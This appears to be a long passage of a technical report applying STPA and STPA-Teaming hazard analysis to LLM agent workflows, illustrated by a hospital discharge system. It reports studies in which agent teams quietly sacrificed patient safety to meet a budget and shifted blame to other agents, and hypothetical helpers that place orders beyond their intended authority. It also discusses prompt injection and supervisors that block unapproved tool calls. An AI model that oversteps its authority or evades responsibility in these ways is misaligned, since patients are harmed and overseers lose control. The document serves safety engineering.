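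The most useful idea for agent workflows comes from the Delta IoT diagram, which shows one representative node instead of every node in the network. That node reads its own sensors and exchanges data and settings with the nodes below it. This works because the nodes have the same role and receive the same kinds of command, so a setting that cuts off one node could cut off any of them. The diagram would be the same for ten nodes or a thousand. It is less suited to hazards that depend on the whole layout, such as two failures that together cut off half a building.

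### A representative helper for the discharge workflow

The hospital could keep its lists of losses and hazards and treat the orchestrator as the managing system, because it decides which agents run and creates new ones. The managed system would be everything that prepares, checks and sends an order. But the orchestrator also sends orders, so the team would have to draw it as two boxes, one in each system, even though both boxes represent the same language model with the same context.

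The team can then match the managing system's components to the orchestrator's activities:

- Monitor: reading agents' results into its context.
- Analyser: judging whether the existing agents are enough.
- Planner: writing a helper's instructions and choosing its tools.
- Executor: making the call that creates the helper.
- Knowledge: its context and any memory it shares with other agents.

Next, the team adds one representative helper with every connection that the software allows a helper to have. Here, that means instructions from the orchestrator, results sent back to it, and the pharmacy tool. Creating this helper is a Type III adaptation because nobody can list all the instructions it might receive. The checks for Type III lead to unsafe control actions such as these:

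- The planner writes the helper's instructions before the monitor has picked up a new test result.
- The planner gives the helper the pharmacy tool without the rule about rereading the record.
- The executor creates a helper but doesn't record that it exists, so the orchestrator doesn't know there is anything to stop.
- The orchestrator doesn't stop the helper after the doctor cancels the discharge.

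The missing rule causes the accident with the substitute medicine, and the team could discover that the rule is missing without knowing anything about shortages or substitutes. The hospital could then require the rule in every helper's instructions. Having the pharmacy tool reject outdated readings, whichever agent sent the order, would also prevent this accident.

A representative helper is a rougher approximation than a representative network node, though, because the nodes all do the same job, while one helper might translate a letter and another might calculate doses. The helpers share the set of connections open to them, so the team can find hazards that come from those connections but may miss hazards that come from the task. For example, the drawing doesn't show that a helper looking for a substitute might confuse two strengths of the same tablet.

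### Where the comparison with self-adaptive systems fails

Diemert and Weber warn that their method may not suit managing systems that lack a monitor, analyser, planner and executor. An orchestrator has these components only in the analyst's diagram. Its language model reads the context and returns a call, so the team can't easily tell whether a bad helper came from poor analysis or poor planning, and can't repair one without risking a change to the other. UNDERSEA, by contrast, generates possible configurations and uses probabilistic model checking to calculate how likely each is to meet the system's requirements.

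Their managing systems also have specified goals. In one Delta IoT scenario, the goals conflict, so the planner produces no plan. That is dangerous, but engineers can detect a missing plan. Suppose an orchestrator has instructions to reread the record before every order and to get the patient home by two o'clock. If it can't do both, it will probably still produce a plan, and nobody has specified which instruction to drop.

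STPA can still be useful because a team can treat the language model as a single controller and analyse its commands without dividing up its reasoning. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* does this for a safety analysis tool and identifies, as one hazard, a call to the model that the tool never logs. In the discharge workflow, the equivalent would be a helper that is missing from the trace. The four components would then prompt the team's thinking, but an engineer could not test them separately.

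Type III also requires the managing system to assess each new configuration before using it, as the water heater does by simulating a new neural network. An orchestrator might not do this. If it creates a helper and continues without an assessment, it has the uncertainty of Type III but doesn't meet the requirements. To meet them, the hospital would have to build a check that runs during the discharge.

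The managing system is also fixed in Diemert and Weber's model. They allow for a controller above it that changes its goals, but not for new managing systems that appear during the run. A helper that can create its own helpers becomes a new managing system, so the control structure is again missing a controller. The team could give the representative helper a "create helper" command, but the drawing still wouldn't show how many helpers exist or which may give orders to others.

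### How the types relate to the levels of runtime choice

The types and the levels both run from little freedom to a lot, but they measure different things. The level describes how freely the model chooses the route, while the type describes what the team can show about safety beforehand. The same level can therefore contain several types:

| Discharge workflow | Level | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The steps run in a fixed order, but a program rewrites the dosing agent's instructions as it learns from past cases | 1 | III |
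| A router picks among branches that are safe for every patient | 2 | I |
| A router picks among branches that are safe only for certain patients | 2 | II |
| The orchestrator chooses the order of calls, and nobody has shown that every route is safe | 3 | III |
| The orchestrator creates a helper that can only book transport home | 4 | 0 |
| The orchestrator creates a helper that can send orders to the pharmacy | 4 | III |

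A change counts as Type 0 only if it has no bearing on safety. Adding a helper that translates the patient's letter does not qualify, because a mistranslated dose could injure the patient, even though the helper looks as harmless as one that books transport.

At level 3, 1,092 of the 5,460 possible routes never call the records agent, and the team is unlikely to examine all the others, so having a finite list of routes isn't enough to make the choice of route Type I or II. Diemert and Weber allow even an infinite number of configurations in Type I if the team can show that each is safe, so whether one argument can cover all the routes matters more than how many there are. If an independent check blocked every order that didn't match the current record, the choice of route would become Type 0 for that hazard, and the orchestrator could still choose any route.

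Using a language model doesn't determine the type either. Diemert and Weber point out that machine learning can't make a system unsafe if it only selects from configurations that are all known to be safe, although it may choose one that performs badly. A language-model router could be Type I for the same reason. Type II will probably be more common in a hospital. The "medicines unchanged" branch, for example, is safe only if the patient's condition hasn't changed either, so the team would need to check whether a test result could reach the router too late.

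## Can hazard analysis cover agents that share or hand over authority?

STPA can cover agents that share or hand over authority if analysts examine combinations of commands as well as single ones. An extension called STPA-Teaming gives them a systematic way to do this. It was designed for teams of pilots, drones and aircraft software, and it is less helpful when an orchestrator can create any number of helpers or when the agents belong to different organisations.

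### Two orders that are safe only separately

Suppose again that a blood pressure medicine is out of stock and the orchestrator creates a helper to order a substitute. Ten minutes later new stock arrives, and the orchestrator resends the original order while the helper orders the substitute. Each order matches the current record and has the right dose, but the patient goes home with two medicines that do the same job, takes both and faints.

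Ordinary STPA examines one command at a time, and neither order is unsafe by itself. A careful team could still write "the helper orders the substitute when the orchestrator has already ordered the original", because every unsafe control action describes the situation in which it occurs. But the four types of unsafe control action don't prompt the team to consider another controller's order as part of that situation.

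Car engineers have run into the same problem. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) extended STPA to look for conflicts between controllers. It tried the extension on three driver-assistance systems and found conflicts that would have stopped them from working together on the road.

### How STPA-Teaming describes a team

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, set out a vocabulary for controllers that work together, with seven dimensions that describe how a team is set up. Kopeikin built STPA-Teaming on this vocabulary in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024). The right-hand column applies the seven dimensions to the discharge workflow at level 4, where the orchestrator can create helpers.

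| Dimension | Possible values | Discharge workflow at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | People, machines or both | A doctor and several agents |
| Hierarchy | One supervises another, they are peers, or a mix | The orchestrator supervises, but two helpers may be peers |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed motives or adversarial | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Local, because most messages pass through the orchestrator |
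| Information exchange | Sending messages, watching each other, or only predicting what the other will do | Messages |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | Prescribed for the four agents, ad hoc for helpers |
| Developmental origins | Designed together, or first meeting in the field | The four agents were designed together, but helpers were not |

The vocabulary also has nine dynamics, which are the ways that controllers interact while they work:

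| Dynamic | What it means | Example in the discharge workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have matching beliefs about the process and each other | The orchestrator and a helper use the same kidney result |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers adjust to each other without one commanding the other | Two helpers agree which of them will contact the pharmacy |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies feedback or an action that another needs | The records agent fetches the weight that the dosing agent needs |
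| Shared authority | Several controllers can give the same command | The orchestrator and a helper can both send orders |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a command over to another | The orchestrator leaves an order to a helper |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes during the work | A helper gets the pharmacy tool once the doctor approves |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who supervises whom changes | A helper starts giving tasks to the dosing agent |
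| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | The orchestrator creates or stops a helper |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | The messaging agent loses its connection to the ward |

Kopeikin and his co-authors classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature in this way, including those in drone light shows, flight formations and collision-avoidance systems. In their sample, systems not yet in use had more complex interactions than those in service, although they warn that the sample isn't representative. This suggests aviation has little operating experience with the kind of collaboration agent workflows already use.

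### From single commands to combinations

STPA-Teaming keeps the four steps of STPA. The losses and hazards stay the same, but the control structure also shows the nine dynamics, and each controller's process model includes its collaborators as well as what it controls. In the discharge example, the orchestrator would need a belief about what the helper is doing, and the analysts would ask where that belief comes from.

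The biggest change is in the third step, where the analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions. Kopeikin and colleagues use two controllers that can each give two commands. Each controller either gives or withholds each of its commands, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analyst looks for situations in which each combination would be unsafe. A separate table covers timing in eight rows, such as "the first controller starts its command before the second ends its own".

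With *n* controllers and *m* commands each, there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations. If the orchestrator and the four agents in the discharge workflow each either act or don't, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, while checking each controller separately would take only ten entries, two for each. If each of the five had two commands, there would be 1,024 combinations, and every new helper with two commands would multiply that number by four.

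Kopeikin keeps this growth under control with an algorithm that works on abstractions of the combinations and automates part of the search. Grouping the 32 combinations by hand shows how much abstraction can save:

| Group | Combinations | What the team has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator sends no order | 16 | Does the patient need the medicine? |
| It sends an order after the records, interaction-check and dosing agents have all acted | 2 | Did they act in a safe order and on current data? |
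| It sends an order although at least one of those three has not acted | 14 | Was the missing step necessary for this patient? |

The team now has three groups to discuss instead of 32 combinations, but grouping can hide a difference that matters. The two combinations in the middle row differ in whether the messaging agent acts. This doesn't affect the order, but a patient who never receives the message may keep taking the old tablets as well. Timing adds more cases, since five controllers that each act once can act in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different sequences.

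In the fourth step, the team explains how each unsafe combination could come about. For the two blood pressure medicines, it would first work out which decisions could produce both orders. The orchestrator might retry because stock has arrived, and the helper might finish the task it was given. The team would then look for causes inside each controller, such as the orchestrator overlooking, in a long context, that the helper is still running. Next, it would look for causes in how the two work together, such as both being able to send orders without telling each other. Finally, it would check everything else, including whether the pharmacy's software would recognise two differently named medicines as duplicates.

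### The four authority problems

Kopeikin groups teams' problems with authority into gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. All four can occur in the discharge workflow even when no agent does its own task badly.

A gap is a necessary action that no controller is assigned to take. For example, the records agent reads that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The interaction-check agent compares medicines with each other, the dosing agent calculates the dose, and the orchestrator confirms that all its agents have replied. No agent compares the medicine with the allergy, so the orchestrator orders a penicillin. This is the row in a table of combinations where no controller performs the allergy check.

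The two orders for blood pressure medicine are an overlap, because two controllers can give the same kind of command and both do. Giving only the orchestrator the pharmacy tool would prevent this, but the helper would then have to ask the orchestrator to send the order, which brings back the delay the helper was supposed to avoid.

Transfers go wrong when information or responsibility is lost between one controller and the next. Suppose the interaction-check agent warns that a new medicine can raise potassium, and the orchestrator decides to wait for the afternoon's blood test. Before the result arrives, it hands the order to a helper, with instructions that include the medicine and dose but omit the warning. The orchestrator stops watching for the result because the order is no longer its task, and the helper hasn't been told to wait for it. This part of STPA-Teaming addresses such transitions,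 which the study of the Swedish forest fire left to later research.

A mismatch is a difference between the authority a controller has and the authority others think it has. For example, an orchestrator tells a helper to "find an equivalent medicine", assuming the helper can only search. But the software gives every helper a copy of the tools held by the agent that created it, including the tool for ordering from the pharmacy. The helper interprets the instruction as including the purchase and sends an order. The orchestrator is waiting for a suggestion, so it has no reason to check the order.

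Reading the agents' instructions would reveal the missing allergy check but not the mismatch, because the permissions are in the software's settings. A team that applies STPA-Teaming to agents therefore has to collect both the instructions and the settings and compare them.

### Evidence from aircraft

Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly together and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The method derives such factors from the dynamics of collaboration, where ordinary STPA offers less guidance, so the result fits the theory. But it is weak evidence that the method is better overall, because a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, as happened with the two analyses of a car's collision-avoidance system. The result also does not show how much STPA-Teaming would miss if a team used it alone.

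Later work supports this. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), applied STPA and STPA-Teaming to aircraft that must keep a laser beam pointed at each other to communicate. The analysis found flaws in coordination as well as failures of single components. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applied a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment's drone certification programme. Observers of the programme's missions had recorded unclear roles and cases in which operators and drones worked towards different goals, so at least some of these problems occur in practice.

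### When every agent leaves safety to the others

The best evidence on shared responsibility among language model agents comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). It follows up on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) by investigating why teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less safely.

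In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager split it into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which had no direct links to each other. All the agents in a run used the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

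The program could not meet both of its goals, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so a program that stayed within it could catch at most half the cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

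With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. They missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task shows that better models don't always make worse teams. Agents built a program that recommended 50 news articles, and had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of the single agent or of the same model in a different team task.

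Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less because someone else could act. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Some passed the problem to another agent or explained it away. Each coding agent had a reason to work only on its own part, because developers train agents to follow instructions and an agent that rewrites everyone else's code can also cause harm.

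The researchers tested this explanation by comparing runs in which agents had tested, noticed and fixed problems to the same extent. If diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, most of it should disappear in that comparison. The figures below are gains over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, across the five models:

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
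|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is good evidence that they cause the advantage, but not proof, because the researchers did not control which runs included a test or a fix. The behaviours were also labelled by another language model that had been given each run's result, although it had to support every label with a quotation from the transcript. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

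Some of the remedies didn't reliably help. These included having separate agents, the other coders or the project manager review each part, and asking the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. A group chat helped some models a little on the sepsis task, but not reliably, and its average gain was not statistically significant.

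The most reliable remedy combined a document with a named safety lead. Before dividing the work, the project manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve for safety, and one coder, the lead, had the authority to change any file to achieve it. The lead alone worked well with some models and unevenly with others. The document alone hardly changed who tested the program, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. With both, Opus 4.6 still scored about 8 points lower than a single agent on the news task.

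In ten further tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. With the other models, the team had trailed the single agent by less. The study tested only Claude models, so a team built on another developer's model might respond differently.

### Would STPA-Teaming have predicted it?

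STPA-Teaming would probably have revealed the basic weakness of the sepsis team. The project manager could run the whole program but had no tools to edit it, while the coders could edit files but were each responsible for only one part. No agent was assigned to test the finished program and fix the problems the test revealed. A table of combinations would have 2⁹ = 512 rows, but the row in which all nine agents omit that test would be hard to overlook.

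The remedies are a harder test of hazard analysis. On paper, making every coder responsible closes the gap in authority, because eight agents can now fix any problem. A team using STPA-Teaming might suspect that each agent would expect another to act, since the method includes each controller's beliefs about its collaborators. But the team could just as reasonably worry about overlap, with eight agents editing the same file. The analysis gives the team no way to decide which is more likely, and they couldn't have used it to predict a gap of 59 points with one model and 1 with another. They would also have found it difficult to foresee the effect of the safety document, which worked without changing any agent's authority.

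Adding "watch for allergies" to every agent's instructions may therefore achieve little, even though it removes the gap from the diagram. The hospital would do better to name one agent to check allergies and let it stop any order. It would still need to test this arrangement with its own model, because a checking agent with the same blind spots as the others may approve their mistakes.

### When no one can see the whole control structure

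In the example so far, the hospital has controlled every agent, but the pharmacy may have its own agent that substitutes cheaper brands, and the family doctor's practice may have one that renews prescriptions. If the hospital stops a medicine on Monday and the practice's agent renews it on Tuesday, the patient takes it while hospital staff believe it was stopped. This is another overlap, but neither diagram shows it, because the hospital's leaves out the practice's agent and the practice's leaves out the orchestrator.

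Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, deal with this situation. They argue that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls can reach. They sort deployments into three tiers according to how much common governance the agents have:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The discharge workflow belongs here as long as it stays inside the hospital.
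- Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules. The hospital, the pharmacy and the practice could agree that only the hospital changes prescriptions in the week after a discharge.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A patient's own shopping agent might order a herbal remedy that interferes with the new medicine, and the hospital would have no agreement with whoever made it.

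The risks accumulate from one tier to the next, while the controls become harder for the deploying organisation to apply. Reid and colleagues therefore identify who can act on each risk, and describe what is missing when nobody can. This complements STPA-Teaming, which can show that two orders are dangerous together but not which organisation could prevent the combination. The hospital also has reason to find out its tier before it draws the control structure, because a safety constraint on the practice's agent isn't binding unless the practice has agreed to it.

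Under federated governance, the organisations could each do an STPA and share which commands their agents can send to the other side, what feedback they expect, and what they assume about the other side. The pharmacy might assume that every hospital order has already had an allergy check, while the hospital assumes that the pharmacy does one. Comparing these assumptions would show that nobody may be doing the check, without either organisation having to reveal its whole system. But organisations may have commercial reasons to keep even this information private, and an agreement doesn't guarantee compliance. The Australian framework leaves out failures in which the people responsible for an agent break the agreed rules. In an open environment, there may be no other party available to share this information.

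### Helpers without a known role

STPA-Teaming is for teams that engineers design, with roles they can describe, but its vocabulary also covers ad hoc roles, changing membership and controllers that first meet in the field. An analyst can therefore record that the orchestrator may create a helper. Listing the unsafe combinations is harder, because the table needs a column for every controller and an entry for every command.

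The representative helper from the extension for self-adaptive systems supplies a column, but the team should draw at least two helpers, each with every tool that the software could give it. A drawing with only one can't show two helpers both ordering a substitute, or one handing an unfinished order to the other.

Some harms arise only when more than two helpers act. Suppose three helpers treat a patient's headache, back pain and fever, and each orders 1.5 grams of paracetamol a day. Any two orders add up to 3 grams, below the usual adult limit of 4, but all three add up to 4.5. A team that drew only two helpers and checked every combination of their actions would find nothing wrong. Adding a third helper to the drawing would reveal this overdose, but smaller doses from four or five helpers could also exceed the limit. As long as the orchestrator can keep creating helpers, a drawing with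 a fixed number of them can't cover every combination.

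## Can limits on what agents may do make a design-time analysis hold?

A design-time analysis can hold for a workflow whose route is chosen at runtime if only a few actions can cause a loss and software outside the agents blocks those actions until fixed conditions are met. The hospital then analyses the conditions, which are the same on every route. Such limits control when an action happens and what must come before it. They do much less to ensure that the action is correct, and they are hard to apply to an agent that can run any command.

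### Conditions on actions instead of lists of routes

The discharge workflow has 5,460 possible routes at level 3, but only two kinds of action, pharmacy orders and messages, reach the outside world. A wrong calculation can't hurt a patient until it leads to one of these. The hospital can therefore attach conditions to "send order" and have the pharmacy tool enforce them, whatever the orchestrator did beforehand.

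Suppose the record has a version number that rises with every new entry. When the interaction-check agent approves an order, the software stamps the approval with the version that the records agent read and a fingerprint of the order, which is a short code computed from the medicine and dose. The pharmacy tool accepts an order only if:

- an approval exists,
- its version number matches the latest version of the record, and
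- its fingerprint matches the order.

These conditions stop an order on any of the 1,092 routes that never call the records agent, because the approval would have no version number. They also stop the order in the blood test example, because the result at noon raises the version number. If the dosing agent changes the dose after the check, the fingerprint no longer matches. A helper that tries to order a substitute needs a new approval for the same reason, even if nobody considered helpers when writing the conditions. Allowing ten calls instead of six multiplies the number of routes by about 256 but leaves the conditions unchanged.

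STPA can supply such conditions, because each unsafe control action specifies the situation in which a command is dangerous. But refusing commands can't make the orchestrator send an order a patient needs. The conditions also apply to one order at a time, so they would let through the two blood pressure medicines and the three paracetamol orders unless the hospital added a rule about everything the patient is taking.

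### From a calendar conflict to enforceable rules

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues describe how to derive rules of this kind. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes, with tools for listing events, changing an event and sending email. A user adds an appointment to be treated for a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. Every tool worked, and the user had approved the move but not the email.

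The process adapts STPA for agents. The developer:

1. Lists the stakeholders, here the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. Asks what each of them values, and turns each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The others value timely news, so a late notice is a loss.
3. Looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as an email containing private details.
4. Decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements. Emails may contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell the other attendees about any change.

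The developer doesn't draw a control structure, so the process doesn't depend on knowing every agent beforehand. It also offers fewer prompts than a full STPA.

A language model could read these requirements and still break them, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules that ordinary software can check. The rule on data flow treats event details as private from anyone who isn't attending, and anything derived from private data as at least as private. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The rule on tool order requires an email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

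To apply the rules, the software needs information on which data are private and which tools send data out. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that has only a few optional labels. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the software can prompt the user.

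Software separate from the agent would intercept each call and enforce four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Discharge workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: always refuse | Private details in an email | An order without a completed check on the current record |
| Mustlist: always require | An email to each attendee after a change | A cancellation to the pharmacy after the doctor cancels a discharge |
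| Allowlist: permit without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change | Reading the patient's record |
| Confirmation: ask a person | Private details that the user may want to share | A dose above the usual range |

The rules can conflict. The most cautious policy in the paper blocks all email once the agent has listed the events, but the agent has to list events to find a clash and then email the attendees if it moves a meeting. The conflict arises because everything the agent reads goes into the same context, so anything it writes later might draw on private data. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, or letting it use only approved templates.

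They checked the approach on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed size for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the policies, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

This shows that, within the model, the rules prevent the leak and leave room for useful work. A violation could still occur in a case larger than those the analyser searched. A search limited to two helpers would have found no violation in the paracetamol example, which needs three. The check also assumed the labels were correct, and it didn't involve a running language model. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept real calls.

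### Checking the graph before the workflow runs

If the developer fixes the possible transitions in advance, software can search them for dangerous paths. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads workflow graphs from four common agent frameworks. One of its checks deletes every human approval step from the graph, then searches for a path from the start to a sensitive tool, so any path it finds avoids approval. The hospital could instead delete the interaction check and search for a path to "send order".

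The researchers tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. Five had structural faults such as dead ends, and ten had no human approval step. The researchers report 75% precision for the approval check, with one false alarm, which implies that only three of the ten were clear problems and six were debatable. In another workflow, the tool found a missing review that ten random runs had not exposed. It checked the structure of a graph with 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second, so speed is not an obstacle. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the test provides little evidence of how common such faults are in practice.

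The tool could mishandle approvals in ways that would matter to a hospital. In one framework, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. It would miss a step called "pharmacist review", and might accept an agent called "humanise letter" as an approval. The tool's language for ordering rules also has no direct way to express "only after". Its sample rule for software releases requires approval after deployment, so a run that deployed before getting approval would pass.

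At level 3 the orchestrator can call any tool at any time, so the search would always find a path to "send order" that avoids the check. The hospital would already know that such a path exists. At level 4 the analysis tool would need to reanalyse the graph whenever an agent joined.

### Refusing an action until its conditions hold

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, place a supervisor between the agent and its tools. It uses a Petri net, the kind of model with circles and markers that researchers applied to the Volvo quarry. Here the net runs alongside the agent, and a marker can represent an approval that the agent uses up. The number of unused approvals is

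initial approvals + approvals given − actions carried out,

and the net refuses any action that would take it below zero. An agent could use a simple "approved" flag repeatedly, but it can spend a marker only once. The marker can also carry a fingerprint of the approved item, so an approval for 5 milligrams wouldn't cover an order for 50.

The supervisor also accounts for events it can't refuse. In the paper's example, an agent releases software, and an incident can freeze all releases at any moment. If a release goes live automatically once it has started, an incident could occur after the start but before the release is live, so no safe supervisor can let any release start. Gu and Zhu found this by computing every state the model could reach. They solved it by splitting the release into two steps, so that the supervisor can still refuse the second.

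The hospital has the same problem, because a blood test result can arrive after the order has gone to the pharmacy. No condition on "send order" can prevent the harm by then, so the hospital would also need to control a later step, such as handing the medicine to the patient.

Gu and Zhu tested the supervisor with a script in place of a language model, using 10,000 runs at each setting. The script sometimes acted too early or obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in text it had read (prompt injection). With no supervisor and no hidden instructions, the script still deployed software without approval in about 15% of runs. A filter for malicious text couldn't have helped in those runs, since they contained none. With the supervisor, the script never deployed without approval at any setting. It finished every task, though the supervisor refused about 1.5 harmless but premature requests per run.

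The count of unapproved deployments was certain to be zero, because the net doesn't allow a deployment without an approval marker. The refusals are more informative, although the script never gave up after a refusal and a real model might.

In a running system, the guarantee also assumes that the net starts in the right state, the software matches each request to the right action, the list of forbidden states is complete, and no action or outside event bypasses the supervisor. An agent that could reach the pharmacy's server from a command line would violate the last assumption, as would a blood test result that never reached the supervisor. The supervisor could query the record just before each order, but it would also have to prevent any change to the record between the query and the order.

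The software matches each request to an action that the net assigns to a particular agent. If a new helper isn't in the net, the supervisor rejects its requests. This is safe, but the helper can't order anything until someone extends the net or lets it send requests through an existing agent.

### Running the agents that the orchestrator skipped

Refusing an order because a check is missing doesn't carry out the check. The system in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the missing checks automatically. It has seven specialist agents, each looking for one warning sign of a dangerous headache, such as a sudden, severe onset. The orchestrator reads the case and lists the specialists to call, but it sometimes fails to call them all, especially when it runs on a small model. Ordinary code then finds the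 specialists it missed and runs them.

The paper describes this step in two ways. According to the main text, the code runs any agents that the orchestrator designated but didn't call. According to a figure caption, the code works out from the case which agents should have run. If the main text is right, the code won't run a necessary specialist that the orchestrator didn't designate. The simplest remedy would be to run all seven every time, which would make this part of the workflow level 1.

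Wu and colleagues tested the system on 90 published cases with five fairly small open models. The best version found an average of 80% of the warning signs in each case, and 60% of the signs it reported were correct. The same model working alone with the same guidelines found 70%, and 49% of the signs it reported were correct. Wu and colleagues consider the system's results insufficient for clinical use. They did not test the forced calls separately, so the gain could have come from dividing the work among specialists. With brief questions instead of guidelines, one smaller model did much worse as a team than alone, so forcing an agent to run is of little use if its answers are poor.

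The four techniques suit different levels of runtime choice:

| Technique | Highest level it suits | What happens beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the workflow graph | 2 | At level 3, an unchecked path always exists. At level 4, the graph also keeps changing |
| Rules on data flow and tool order | 3 | At level 4, every new tool needs labels that the hospital can trust |
| Petri-net supervisor | 3 | At level 4, the supervisor refuses helpers that aren't in the net |
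| Forced calls to skipped agents | 3, with a fixed list of specialists | At level 4, the code has no complete list to compare with the calls |

### A permitted order can still be wrong

Gu and Zhu's guarantee doesn't cover whether the content of a permitted action is right. They leave that check to a separate validator, which they don't analyse, and warn that a person might approve something harmful. In the hospital, the interaction-check agent could read the current record, miss a dangerous dose and approve the order.

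Conditions on "send order" would make every run include the check, but that helps little if the check often misses errors. If it misses half of them, as in the fault tree example with a shared model, the risk of a wrong dose falls by only about 5%.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of enforcement can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with the user's intentions before the agent acts, but it can judge the surroundings only after observing them, and the execution only as it happens. The late blood test supports this general point. The claim that exactly three layers are necessary is less convincing for a hospital workflow, because the paper's main example is a robot and the third layer deals with physical movement.

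Failure rates change with the model, as Bensalem and colleagues also note, but the supervisor's rules on the order of actions hold whatever a model proposes. A new model could still propose worse doses or cause more refusals.

### Missing and wrong labels

Rules about data and tools work only if someone has described the tools correctly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has optional labels, including whether a tool is read-only and whether its changes are destructive. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these labels are hints that software must not trust unless the tool comes from a trusted server (a program that offers tools).

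Many tools have no safety labels. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers and succeeded with 195. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no safety labels. A separate census in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that only 12.9% of tools had an applicable label for whether their changes were destructive. MCP cautiously treats an unlabelled tool as destructive by default, but if people must confirm every call to such a tool, they could get so many requests that they stop reading them.

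Software can't easily fill the gap by guessing which tools are destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports a search of 1,000 code repositories for destructive tools, using clues such as verbs and descriptions. The search missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mentioned the protocol's built-in way for a server to request input from a person.

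Some labelling errors are much more dangerous than others. *Atomix* (2026) describes software that runs tool calls as transactions and relies on descriptions of their effects. The researchers introduced different types of error into these descriptions, in 200 trials each. Describing a tool's scope too broadly caused no violations, while describing it too narrowly caused 66. Putting actions in the wrong class of effect let 17 irreversible actions through. A hospital that is unsure how much a tool can affect should therefore assume the broader scope.

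The discharge workflow has only one pharmacy tool, and the hospital controls it, so a person can check its label against the code. Labels are a bigger problem when agents use tools from outside the hospital.

### General-purpose agents and new tools

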